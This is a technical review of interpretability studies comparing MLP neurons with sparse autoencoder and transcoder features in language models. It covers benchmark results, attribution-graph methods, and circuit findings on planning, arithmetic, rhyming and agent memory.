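In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher logit than "has". They scored each neuron by its estimated contribution to this gap, kept the highest-scoring neurons, and fixed all the others at their average activation. Keeping about 200 of the model's nearly 460,000 neurons preserved almost the whole gap. Fixing only those 200 removed almost all of it. Circuits of SAE features had to be about as large to do as well.

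Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output vector instead of its hidden units. No nonlinearity acts on each output coordinate separately, so there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful. Switching to the hidden units made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the improvement came from a better scoring method called RelP, which computes gradients while holding constant the attention scores, the normalisation and part of the activation function. Dunefsky and colleagues did much the same when tracing transcoder circuits.

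Even a small set of neurons can have many connections. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 connections to preserve 80% of the gap. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their benchmark compares neurons with SAEs rather than transcoders, so it doesn't show that neurons give circuits as small as transcoder features do.

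They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", similar to those other researchers had found in a different model with a cross-layer transcoder. For five of the six groups, strengthening or suppressing the group changed the model's answer as expected. This is good evidence that those neurons matter, but because they chose the neurons for their descriptions, we don't know whether the other 234 fit the same explanation.

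In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts without first choosing which behaviours to study. They recorded the most influential neurons at the end of each prompt and grouped those that appeared together unusually often. On new prompts, they then removed each group, and separately removed everything else in the same layers.

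One group has six neurons, spread over six layers, that make the model continue "an" with a word starting with a vowel. Removing them changed the model's predictions greatly (median KL divergence 4.99). Keeping only these six and four neurons that are influential on a large share of all prompts, while removing the other roughly 86,000 neurons in those layers, preserved the predictions almost perfectly (0.053). The six are partly redundant, since removing any one of them made almost no difference.

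Such groups of a few neurons are enough for some common behaviours, but they are far from explaining the whole model. Shilov and colleagues found a group that was both necessary and sufficient in at least one layer for 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The figure for at least twelve layers was 3.3%. The search considers only the last token of each prompt and may miss groups that exist, so the true share could be higher.

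### Benchmark scores for neurons

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether neurons are really harder to interpret. They ran neurons through SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. These are some of the results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Units | Explanations predict activations | Sparse probing | Absorption (lower is better) | Variance explained |
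|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.025 | 64% |
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.087 | 70% |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 16% |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.007 | 100% |

The MLP's neurons score close to the learned features, but so do neurons with random weights. In sparse probing, the random neurons even score higher than the ten strongest real ones. The similar scores are therefore as much evidence that the tests discriminate poorly as that the real neurons are comparable to the learned features.

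The methods differ more clearly in the human ratings. One of the researchers judged 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from, and found a pattern in 27 transcoder features, 18 neurons from the version that keeps the ten strongest, 15 SAE features and 14 ordinary neurons. Chance would produce a gap as large as 27 to 14 only about 1% of the time. Most of the transcoder's advantage came from features for surface patterns, such as a particular word. For higher-level concepts, the counts were 11 for transcoder features and 8 for ordinary neurons. Ye and colleagues emphasise the comparison on higher-level concepts and conclude that the methods are about equally good. The ratings favour transcoders more than this conclusion suggests, but they cover one layer and depend on one person's judgement.

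Ye and colleagues also compared the transcoder's decoder vectors with the neurons' output vectors. For 66% of the transcoder's features, no neuron had a cosine similarity above 0.3, and only 3% had a neuron above 0.9. They could not tell whether the transcoder had split the neurons' activity into simpler parts or learned features that the original layer doesn't have.

### A gated neuron as two units

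Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski studied that question in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), using 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. These models all have gated MLP layers, in which each neuron has two input vectors, w_gate and w_up. A transcoder feature detects only one direction, so comparing the two first requires a single input direction for each neuron.

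As before, the activation is σ(g) times u, where g and u are the input's dot products with these two vectors. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to gu, which we can rewrite as

gu = ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

The activation is about 9 if g = 3 and u = 3, about −9 if g = 3 and u = −3, and zero if u = 0. The neuron is therefore strongly positive when the input points along w_gate + w_up, and strongly negative when it points along w_gate − w_up. Strong positive and strong negative activations are about equally common, which is why Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units with opposite output vectors.

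Most of a neuron's activations are close to zero, and a few are very large. The pruned MLP layer described earlier keeps only the strongest activations on each token, here usually 32 to 128 per layer. Ranking activations works better than using a fixed threshold because in some models they grow about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones.

### Neuron features

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature that closely matches one of the MLP's own neurons. Its encoder vector must have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the neuron's input direction, and its decoder vector must meet the same requirement with that neuron's output vector. In Gemma 3 4B, whose vectors have 2,560 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.7 for both vectors is far above chance. A feature that matches at 0.7 still isn't an exact copy, because about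 half of each vector's squared length lies in other directions.

This table gives the share of neuron features at a threshold of 0.7 in six of the 13 transcoders:

| Language model | Share of all features, later half of layers | Share of active features, earlier half | Share of active features, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
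| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |

Across all 13 transcoders, neuron features made up 14% to 59% of the active features in the second half of the layers, and more than half in seven of the 13. With a threshold of 0.6 at a single layer two thirds of the way through each model, the range was 38% to 83%. The common summary that about half of the active features in late layers are neuron features is therefore fair for many transcoders but not all.

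Neuron features make up a much larger share of active features than of all features because they are active more than ten times as often as the others on average. If 10% of the features are neuron features and each is active ten times as often as the others, they account for 100 of every 190 activations, or 53%. Ye and colleagues found so few matches because they counted every feature equally, regardless of how often it was active, and used a stricter threshold.

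Neuron features also behave like their neurons. Given one token on which a neuron feature is active and one on which it isn't, the neuron's activation is higher on the first about 98% of the time. But the feature is typically active only about a third as often as the neuron, because it responds only to the neuron's stronger activations. A neuron's strong activations are easier to interpret than its weak ones, so a neuron feature can look less polysemantic than its neuron without detecting anything new. This may partly explain the transcoders' lead in automatic interpretability scores.

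Surprisingly, training finds the MLP's neurons even though it uses only the layer's inputs and outputs. Chalnev had assumed that two MLPs with the same input-output behaviour would probably use the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested something close to this by training a new gated MLP to copy a layer of Gemma 3 4B. A copy with as many neurons as the original matched 73% of the original neurons at a threshold of 0.7, but a copy with half as many matched only 28%, and one with a quarter as many matched 6%.

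### Matching the layer's slopes

The other features could still describe something real, such as a combination of several neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for signs of this in three ways. The first used the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of how fast each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. If a feature matches part of the MLP's computation, its own Jacobian should resemble part of the layer's.

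A transcoder's slopes are simple to calculate, because each active feature contributes the product of its decoder and encoder vectors, and the contributions add up. In the earlier toy case, the active feature had encoder vector (1, 0) and decoder vector (0, 2), so the second output rises by 2 for every unit of the first input, and the other three slopes are zero. Suppose the real layer has the same slope of 2, but also has a slope of 1 from the first input to the first output and from the second input to the second output. The cosine similarity between the two sets of slopes is then 4/(2√6), or about 0.82.

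At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's similarity to the MLP layer was only about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same score, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. Five other Gemma transcoders had much the same pattern in late layers. The pruned MLP layer, with the same number of active units, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

This is strong evidence that neuron features account for most of the agreement in slopes, but weaker evidence that the other features are wrong. A transcoder is trained to match the layer's outputs on real text. If real inputs hardly ever vary in some direction, the transcoder's slope in that direction barely affects the loss, yet the Jacobian comparison weights it as much as any other. A feature could therefore be accurate on every real input and still score badly.

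Slopes also describe only the effect of very small changes. Circuit experiments often remove a feature completely, which is a large change, and the study didn't compare how the two networks respond to that. Ladner and Althoff prove limits on how far a transcoder's output can differ from the MLP's over a whole neighbourhood of inputs, but these limits apply to the transcoder as a whole, so they can't show whether neuron features are more accurate than the rest.

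### Training again from a different start

Real units of the MLP should reappear in a second transcoder trained from different random weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a feature as recurring if the second transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original's. All of these runs were on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

In a TopK transcoder with about 32,000 features, roughly 9,800 features recurred, and 78% of those were neuron features. Widening the transcoder to about a million features raised the number that recurred only to 22,000, which is close to 20,480, twice the number of neurons in the layer. A little under half of those 22,000 were neuron features.

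The training method makes a large difference, however. These are the counts for transcoders with about 262,000 features:

| Training method | Neuron features | Recurring features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 14,000 | 21,000 |
| TopK, different training code | 14,000 | 28,000 |
| JumpReLU, same code as the second row | 13,000 | 67,000 |

Even if every neuron feature in the JumpReLU transcoder recurred, more than 50,000 recurring features would match no single neuron. This contradicts the paper's broad claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP. The exception matters in practice because the widely used Gemma Scope transcoders are JumpReLU transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski list these features as unexplained.

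A feature that doesn't recur in a second run may still describe something real. Suppose a layer represents a quantity as a position on a circle, and a transcoder covers the circle with three evenly spaced features. If the second run places its features 60 degrees further around, each has a cosine of 0.5 with its nearest counterpart. None of them would count as recurring, although both sets describe the same circle.

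### Distance from the starting weights

The third test compares each feature's encoder vector after training with its random starting vector. In a TopK transcoder, neuron features ended up almost perpendicular to their starting vectors. The other features had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs, and many had hardly moved. Part of what these other features detect therefore comes from their random initialization.

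Again, the result does not hold for JumpReLU, where most of the features that were ever active had moved a long way, whether or not they matched a neuron. The TopK runs were also short, at about half a billion tokens compared with 10 billion in Zhao and colleagues' recipe, so longer training might have moved more of the features.

If starting weights persist through training, one can choose better ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski used neuron initialization, which starts every encoder vector at the input direction of a randomly chosen neuron, plus a little noise. The share of features with an encoder cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. In a similar pair of transcoders, neuron initialization raised the FVU only from 0.195 to 0.209 and lowered the KL divergence from 1.29 to 1.16.

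Two very different sets of features can thus have nearly the same reconstruction error, so a low error is not a reason to prefer one set to the other. The share of features that match neurons also depends partly on how the transcoder was trained. Features that match a neuron after starting from random weights are more informative, because their starting weights were not biased toward that neuron.

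### Lower KL divergence with a higher FVU

Shabalin and Piotrowski found on several models that a pruned MLP layer with a trained linear map beats transcoders on KL divergence but not on FVU. When they added further trained corrections, the FVU fell but the KL divergence stayed about the same.

The two measures can disagree in this way if pruning mainly removes parts of the output that later layers hardly use. Suppose a layer's output has two perpendicular parts, each of length 10. A few strong neurons produce the first part, which determines the prediction, and thousands of weak neurons produce the second, which later layers hardly use. Pruning the weak neurons removes the second part. This gives a squared error of 100 out of 200, or an FVU of 0.5 if the average output is zero, but barely changes the prediction. A transcoder that reproduces the second part perfectly but shrinks the first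 from 10 to 7 has a squared error of 9, or an FVU of 0.045, yet it harms the prediction more.

The comparison was not quite even, though, because the linear map was trained with a direct penalty on changes in the model's predictions as well as on squared error, while transcoder training usually penalises only squared error. Finetuning the transcoders in the same way might have closed some of the gap. The linear map also changes each neuron's output vector, since multiplying the layer's output by a matrix has the same effect as multiplying every neuron's output vector by it. The neurons' activations stay the same. Without the map, the pruned neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found.

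Results for attribution graphs are also mixed. With 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs built from the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than graphs built from neurons, but graphs built from TopK transcoders did not.

### Addition, line breaks and distress

Neuron features also appear in circuits researchers had already studied. Feucht and colleagues had found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that perform addition in base 10. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy on addition from about 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched three transcoders for features that write in the same output directions. In one with 131,072 features, they found 87 such features, 63 of which closely matched one of the 28 neurons.

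| Contributions removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| The other 24 | no noticeable drop |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

They conclude that the 24 weaker matches are artefacts of incomplete training, but the combined result makes this doubtful. Removing the 24 has no effect while the other 63 are in place, but once the 63 are gone, removing the 24 as well causes a further drop of 45 percentage points. The weaker matches may be partly redundant with the stronger ones, much as the six "an" neurons are with each other.

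The second case concerns line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that each activate at a certain distance from the start of a line, which helps the model predict when the line will end. Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of fixed width and found similar features in Gemma 3 4B. Seven of the eight clearest features at layer 20 each peaked at nearly the same positions as a single neuron. A looser search through all 34 layers found 142 features with some peak, but only 27 of these matched a neuron's weights.

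Neurons alone can also guide a change to a model. Gemma 3 27B often becomes apologetic and distressed when a user repeatedly rejects its answers to an impossible puzzle. An attribution graph made of neurons, filtered by a language model, pointed to 41 neurons linked to apology and emotion. Reversing and strengthening the output of these neurons cut the share of conversations with clear distress from 66% to 31%, with no loss on two general benchmarks. The experiment did not try the same change with transcoder features, so it does not show that neurons work better than they do.

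### Phrases, the colour red and early layers

Transcoders show their clearest advantage in detecting specific two-word phrases, such as "social security" or "public health". Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 phrases from web text. For each phrase, they chose the feature or neuron in the first six layers that best separated text containing the phrase from text containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the passage that most strongly activated that unit contained the phrase.

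| Language model | Units | Top passage contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma Scope transcoder features | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | neurons | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | features of a transcoder trained at several widths at once | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | features of a plain TopK transcoder | about 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | neurons | 0.6% |

A classifier that uses eight neurons separates the two kinds of text almost perfectly, nearly as well as one that uses eight transcoder features. But no single neuron is specific to the phrase. The best neuron for "social security" may be more active on the phrase than on either word alone, and still be most active on something unrelated. A circuit is much easier to read when one feature means "social security" than when eight neurons together indicate it. The Qwen results show that not every transcoder has this advantage, and that it depends heavily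 on how the transcoder was trained.

Neurons did better on broader concepts, such as sentiment or programming language. With one unit per task, neurons in Gemma 3 4B beat transcoder features on 70 of 113 classification tasks and lost on 18. Ye and colleagues found the opposite in sparse probing, but they used different tasks and did not split neurons by sign.

The "red" example suggests how a transcoder can improve on neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. All three respond to "red", but one also responds to "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-sounding tokens such as "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had two features whose strongest activations were all on "red". Each feature's decoder vector was roughly a weighted sum of a few neurons' output vectors. For one feature, the weighted sum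 of four neurons' output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder vector, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron.

This is how a transcoder would ideally resolve polysemanticity, but it is a single prompt. On the same prompt, the Gemma Scope transcoder had only neuron features for the three neurons, including one that also mixed "red" with "transparent". Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders in which every feature belongs to one neuron and can be active only when that neuron is among the strongest. This constraint raised the FVU only from 0.195 to 0.221. Many features may therefore each cover one of the things a single neuron responds to.

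The earlier comparison on Gemma 3 4B showed that transcoder features also have an advantage at weaker activations, where neurons become harder to tell apart. A neuron's strong activations may be enough to trace the main steps of a circuit, but not to predict everything the neuron will respond to.

The case for neurons is weakest in early layers. Neuron features made up at most a third of the features in the early part of attribution graphs, and usually less when the graphs kept only the most influential features. Early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make learned features most useful there. But the learned features may also be less faithful in those layers. The phrase test can't determine whether they are, because it shows what a feature detects, not whether the MLP layer uses it. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain how far the original model represents the phrases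 and the colour as separate units.

The study covers base models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, mostly on English text, and relies on automated measures of interpretability. It tested recurrence and starting weights in only one layer, so those results may not hold in early layers, where transcoders seem to add the most.

### Mixture-of-experts models

All 13 transcoders imitate MLPs from dense models, which use every neuron on every token. Many newer models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small MLPs (the experts) and sends each token through only a few of them. These layers have far more neurons, and *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that the neurons are consistently less polysemantic than those of dense models, especially when each token goes through a smaller share of the experts.

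The phrase test supports the same conclusion. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the best neuron's top passage contained the phrase 20.1% of the time. This rate is far below the Gemma Scope transcoder's 75.6%, but close to that of the better of the two Qwen transcoders and well above the rates for neurons in either dense model.

A transcoder also has less room to improve on a layer's neurons when the layer has many of them. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, or about 263,000 units after splitting them by sign, which is as many as a typical transcoder has features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on such a layer and found matches for only about a quarter of the layer's neurons. They recommend against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models.

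## Circuit studies on larger models

Dunefsky and colleagues traced their circuits in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Researchers have since used the same kind of transcoder, one per layer, to explain the outputs of models with up to 14 billion parameters. A graph of features is only a hypothesis about the model, and the evidence for it is what happened when researchers altered the features.

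### Building graphs with circuit-tracer

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, introduced an open-source library of the same name, and the three studies below all build their graphs in the way it does. The library starts from the model's most likely next tokens and works backwards:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the active features, the attention scores and the scale of each normalisation step.
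2. Swap each MLP layer for its transcoder plus the transcoder's error on this prompt. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, but only on this prompt.
3. For each output token, and then for the most influential features, compute the contribution of every earlier node.
4. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

Step 3 gives the same attributions as the 2024 formula, but a single backward pass sums all the routes through attention heads, so the heads are no longer separate nodes.

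The main change from the 2024 algorithm is in what the graph keeps. The greedy search kept the N strongest paths at each step. Circuit-tracer computes all the contributions to thousands of nodes, then ranks nodes by their total influence on the output, using a measure from Ameisen and colleagues. If A is the matrix of contributions, with signs dropped and each node's inputs scaled to add up to 1, the influence matrix is

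B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where the power of A is the number of steps in a path. Suppose feature P contributes 3 to an output and feature Q contributes −1, while Q and a prompt token contribute 2 each to P. Then P accounts for 0.75 of the output and Q for 0.25, and Q accounts for half of P. Q's influence is 0.25 directly plus 0.75 × 0.5 through P, or 0.625. The measure adds these two effects even though one lowers the output and the other raises it.

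Pruning by influence is also better at keeping causes that are spread over many features, which the greedy search tends to miss. If one feature contributes 3 to an output and a hundred others contribute 0.05 each, a rule that keeps 80% of the influence has to keep the large feature and 68 of the small ones. The drawback is a larger graph, and people still have to label its features and group similar ones by hand.

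The library can also test a graph. To change a feature's activation from z to z′, it adds

W_dec(z′ − z)

to the output of the real MLP layer. In the earlier toy case, the active feature had activation 1.5 and decoder vector (0, 2), so setting it to zero subtracts (0, 3) from the layer's real output of (0.2, 2.8). Whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce stays in place, which makes this a test on the original model.

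Hanna and colleagues give a small example on Gemma 2 2B, using the per-layer transcoders from Lieberum and colleagues. The model normally continues a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan's sport with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the features for Spanish text to −2 times their usual values, the model continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". As the graph predicted, only the language changed and not the subject, though this is a single continuation of one prompt.

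### Why Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of its own layer and of each later layer. The reconstruction of an MLP's output is the sum of what the features in that layer and all earlier layers write to it. Ameisen and colleagues chose this design mainly because it shortens graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and a single missing feature would have broken the chain. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in layer 1. But it hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, so if the original model has that loop, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

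Cross-layer transcoders also take more compute and memory, because a 36-layer model needs 666 decoder matrices instead of the 36 that per-layer transcoders need. At its release, circuit-tracer included cross-layer transcoders only for a 1B Llama model and Gemma 2 2B, but it had per-layer ones for Qwen 3 models up to 14B.

### Latent planning in Qwen 3

Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen used those Qwen 3 transcoders, which have 163,840 ReLU features per layer, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They asked whether a model settles on a word before writing the words that lead up to it, and set two conditions for calling this planning:

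- **Forward planning:** an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later, after at least one other token.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to produce earlier words that suit it.

A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas". This isn't backward planning, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was.

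Both conditions are causal, since activations can predict future words even when a model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama 3 8B, a small classifier could often predict the animal from the activations at the last prompt token (F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7). They then replaced that token's activations in every layer with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. In every model tested, the animal from the other prompt appeared less than 10% of the time.

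The main task used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an", but only because "accountant" follows it. The 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a". On a similar task with "is" and "are", small models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they had computed the number but did not use it to choose the verb.

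In the 14B model's graph, features for "accountant" fed into features that promoted "an". To test this across the dataset, Hanna and Ameisen selected features that were active on the last prompt word and either promoted the planned noun or had it in at least five of the ten passages that activated them most. When a model had answered correctly, setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When it had answered incorrectly, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect when the answer was "a", which the models favour anyway. Multiplying random active features didn't help.

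The "accountant" features influence the prediction of "an" mostly through later features rather than by directly raising its logit. When the researchers repeated the changes with all other features frozen, the effects were much weaker, and multiplying hurt as often as it helped.

Swapping in features for a noun that takes the other article would be a stricter test than using random features as a control. The paper comes closest to this with Chinese measure words, which vary with the noun much as English has "a loaf of bread" but "a sheet of paper". In ten sentences, the researchers suppressed the features for the planned noun and boosted those from another sentence. The measure word changed to the expected one in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52.2% in the strongest. Freezing the other features roughly halved the effect. Ten sentences is a small sample, but the change had to produce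 one particular word, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A Spanish task with "el" and "la" failed, apparently because the models had few planning features for it.

All these tasks involve planning only a word or so ahead. To test planning over a longer span, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines of rhyming couplets. The 14B model completed about 60% with an exact rhyme. Its graphs suggested that it writes most of the second line before processing the rhyme. Near the end, "near end of line" features cause attention to copy rhyme features from the first line's last word.

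Several interventions supported this account:

- Boosting the "near end of line" features early in the line made models above 0.6B rhyme more than two tokens early.
- Reversing those features cut the rhyming rate below 20% in the same models, on couplets they had all rhymed before.
- Redirecting five attention heads away from the end of the first line also reduced rhyming, though less. This test matters because the graphs can't explain attention scores.

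The researchers then suppressed the rhyme features on the first line and boosted those from another couplet. The larger models showed forward planning by switching to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme changed too, but they suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. With the boost still on, models were as likely to reach the new rhyme from their original line as from the altered one.

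This is fairly good evidence against strong backward planning in these couplets, but it isn't conclusive. The rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of them, and those might have shaped the line. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that a "rabbit" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku shaped the line leading up to the rhyme. In Qwen 3 14B, the nearest equivalent was a set of features that promote one upcoming word, such as "night". Boosting them in ordinary stories sometimes produced whole phrases like "in the night", but only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the word and had adapted to it.

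### Reasoning errors in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct

Zhao and colleagues hypothesized that when a model makes a mistake in step-by-step reasoning, the graph for that step has a different structure from the graph for a correct step. They used the TopK transcoders described earlier.

The researchers built a graph at the last token of each reasoning step, pruned it, and summarized it in a set of numbers. These included the number of active features, their average strength, their spread across layers, the density of connections, and the probability of the model's top next token. A classifier then used these numbers to predict whether the step was wrong.

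The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems.

| Task | Wrong steps | Graph classifier | Best baseline | Graph classifier trained on another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false logic | 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.46–0.62 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.55–0.70 |
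| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.44–0.57 |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, but little of it carries over from one kind of problem to another. Training on all three tasks together recovered most of the lost performance. Even on arithmetic, the classifier is far from practical use. When set to catch 95% of the errors, it also flags 37% of the correct steps. In 100,000 steps with 1,200 errors, it would catch 1,140 errors and raise about 36,600 false alarms.

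The circuit's shape also seems to matter less than the paper's emphasis on structure suggests. Removing the measures of density, connections and path length lowered the arithmetic score only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the statistics on feature strength and influence lowered it to 0.883. None of the baselines used transcoder activations without a graph, so we don't know how much the graph itself adds.

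The timing of the graphs also makes the results harder to interpret. A graph built at the last token of a step explains what the model will write next, when any mistake in the step is already in the text. Graphs built before the step are more relevant to the cause of the error. They scored 0.86 on arithmetic and 0.69 on logic, and did as well as the last-token graphs on GSM8K.

Zhao and colleagues also corrected two of the model's mistakes by altering features. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. A multiplication feature in the last layer was unusually active, and setting it to zero made the model add first and get the right answer, 147. In the other case, boosting a multiplication feature made the model handle a minus sign correctly.

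Two chosen successes are weak evidence that the error patterns cause mistakes, because there were no random controls and no count of failed attempts. A feature in the last layer can affect only the scores for the next token, since no attention or MLP layer comes after it. Setting such a feature to zero may simply have made the word "Multiply" less likely. According to the paper, all analysis after transcoder training used a model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, so these corrections don't show how the original Llama would respond.

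### Memory operations in Qwen 3 and Gemma 3

Some AI agents keep a store of facts between conversations. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, studied the three calls to a language model that maintain and use such a store. "Write" extracts facts from a conversation, "manage" decides whether to add, update or delete a memory or leave it unchanged, and "read" answers a question from the stored facts. They hypothesized that each call has its own circuit, and that the circuits appear at different model sizes.

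For each call, they zeroed the ten features that recurred most often across graphs and measured the change in the probability of the model's chosen token. The table gives the difference between this change and the change from zeroing random features in the same layers.

| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
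| Qwen 3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

This is stronger evidence than the two arithmetic corrections because it includes held-out prompts, random controls and two model families. It supports the claim that a few features matter for "manage" in small models. The broader claim, that small models learn to manage memories before they can write them, depends on the prompt format. In a second memory system, whose "write" call produces keywords and tags instead of sentences, the 0.6B model already had a sizeable "write" effect.

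Features that strongly affect one token may also have little effect on the whole task. Removing ten "write" features from the 4B model had the largest effect in the table. Yet when Mao and colleagues set a broader group of "write" and "read" features to zero in the running memory system, the share of facts it recalled fell only from 83.8% to 79.4%. In the 14B model, the share rose from 92.2% to 96.8%. It fell sharply only in the 8B model, from 90% to 24%.

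They also used the circuits to identify which call had caused a wrong answer. On 193 failures of the 8B model, this method was right in 76.2% of cases, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the full record, a difference of six cases. The reference labels came partly from another language model, which agreed with people only 79% to 84% of the time, so the comparison doesn't establish that circuits are better.

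### Interventions and readings of the graph

Some findings in these papers come only from the graphs. For example, when a Qwen 3 model correctly produced "an", more of the graph's influence passed through the planning features than when it failed to do so. This agrees with the intervention results but isn't an independent test, because the graph and its influence scores both depend on the transcoders.

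| Finding | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|
| Features for a coming noun affect the choice of "an" | changed features in the original Qwen 3 models, with random controls |
| Rhyme features determine the rhyme but don't prepare the line for it | swapped features in the original Qwen 3 models |
| Features for Spanish text determine the output language | changed features in the original Gemma 2 2B, on one prompt |
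| A few features affect memory decisions in small models | removed features with random controls and attention fixed; the paper describes the altered model inconsistently |
| Multiplication features cause two arithmetic mistakes | changed features in Llama with its MLP layers replaced |
| Wrong reasoning steps have different graphs | classified graphs, without an intervention |
| More influence passes through planning features when "an" is correct | measured influence in the graph |

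The graph has some predictive value. In their 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another, as read from the graph, with the effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They used cross-layer transcoders. Predictions from per-layer graphs may be less reliable because their replacement scores are lower.
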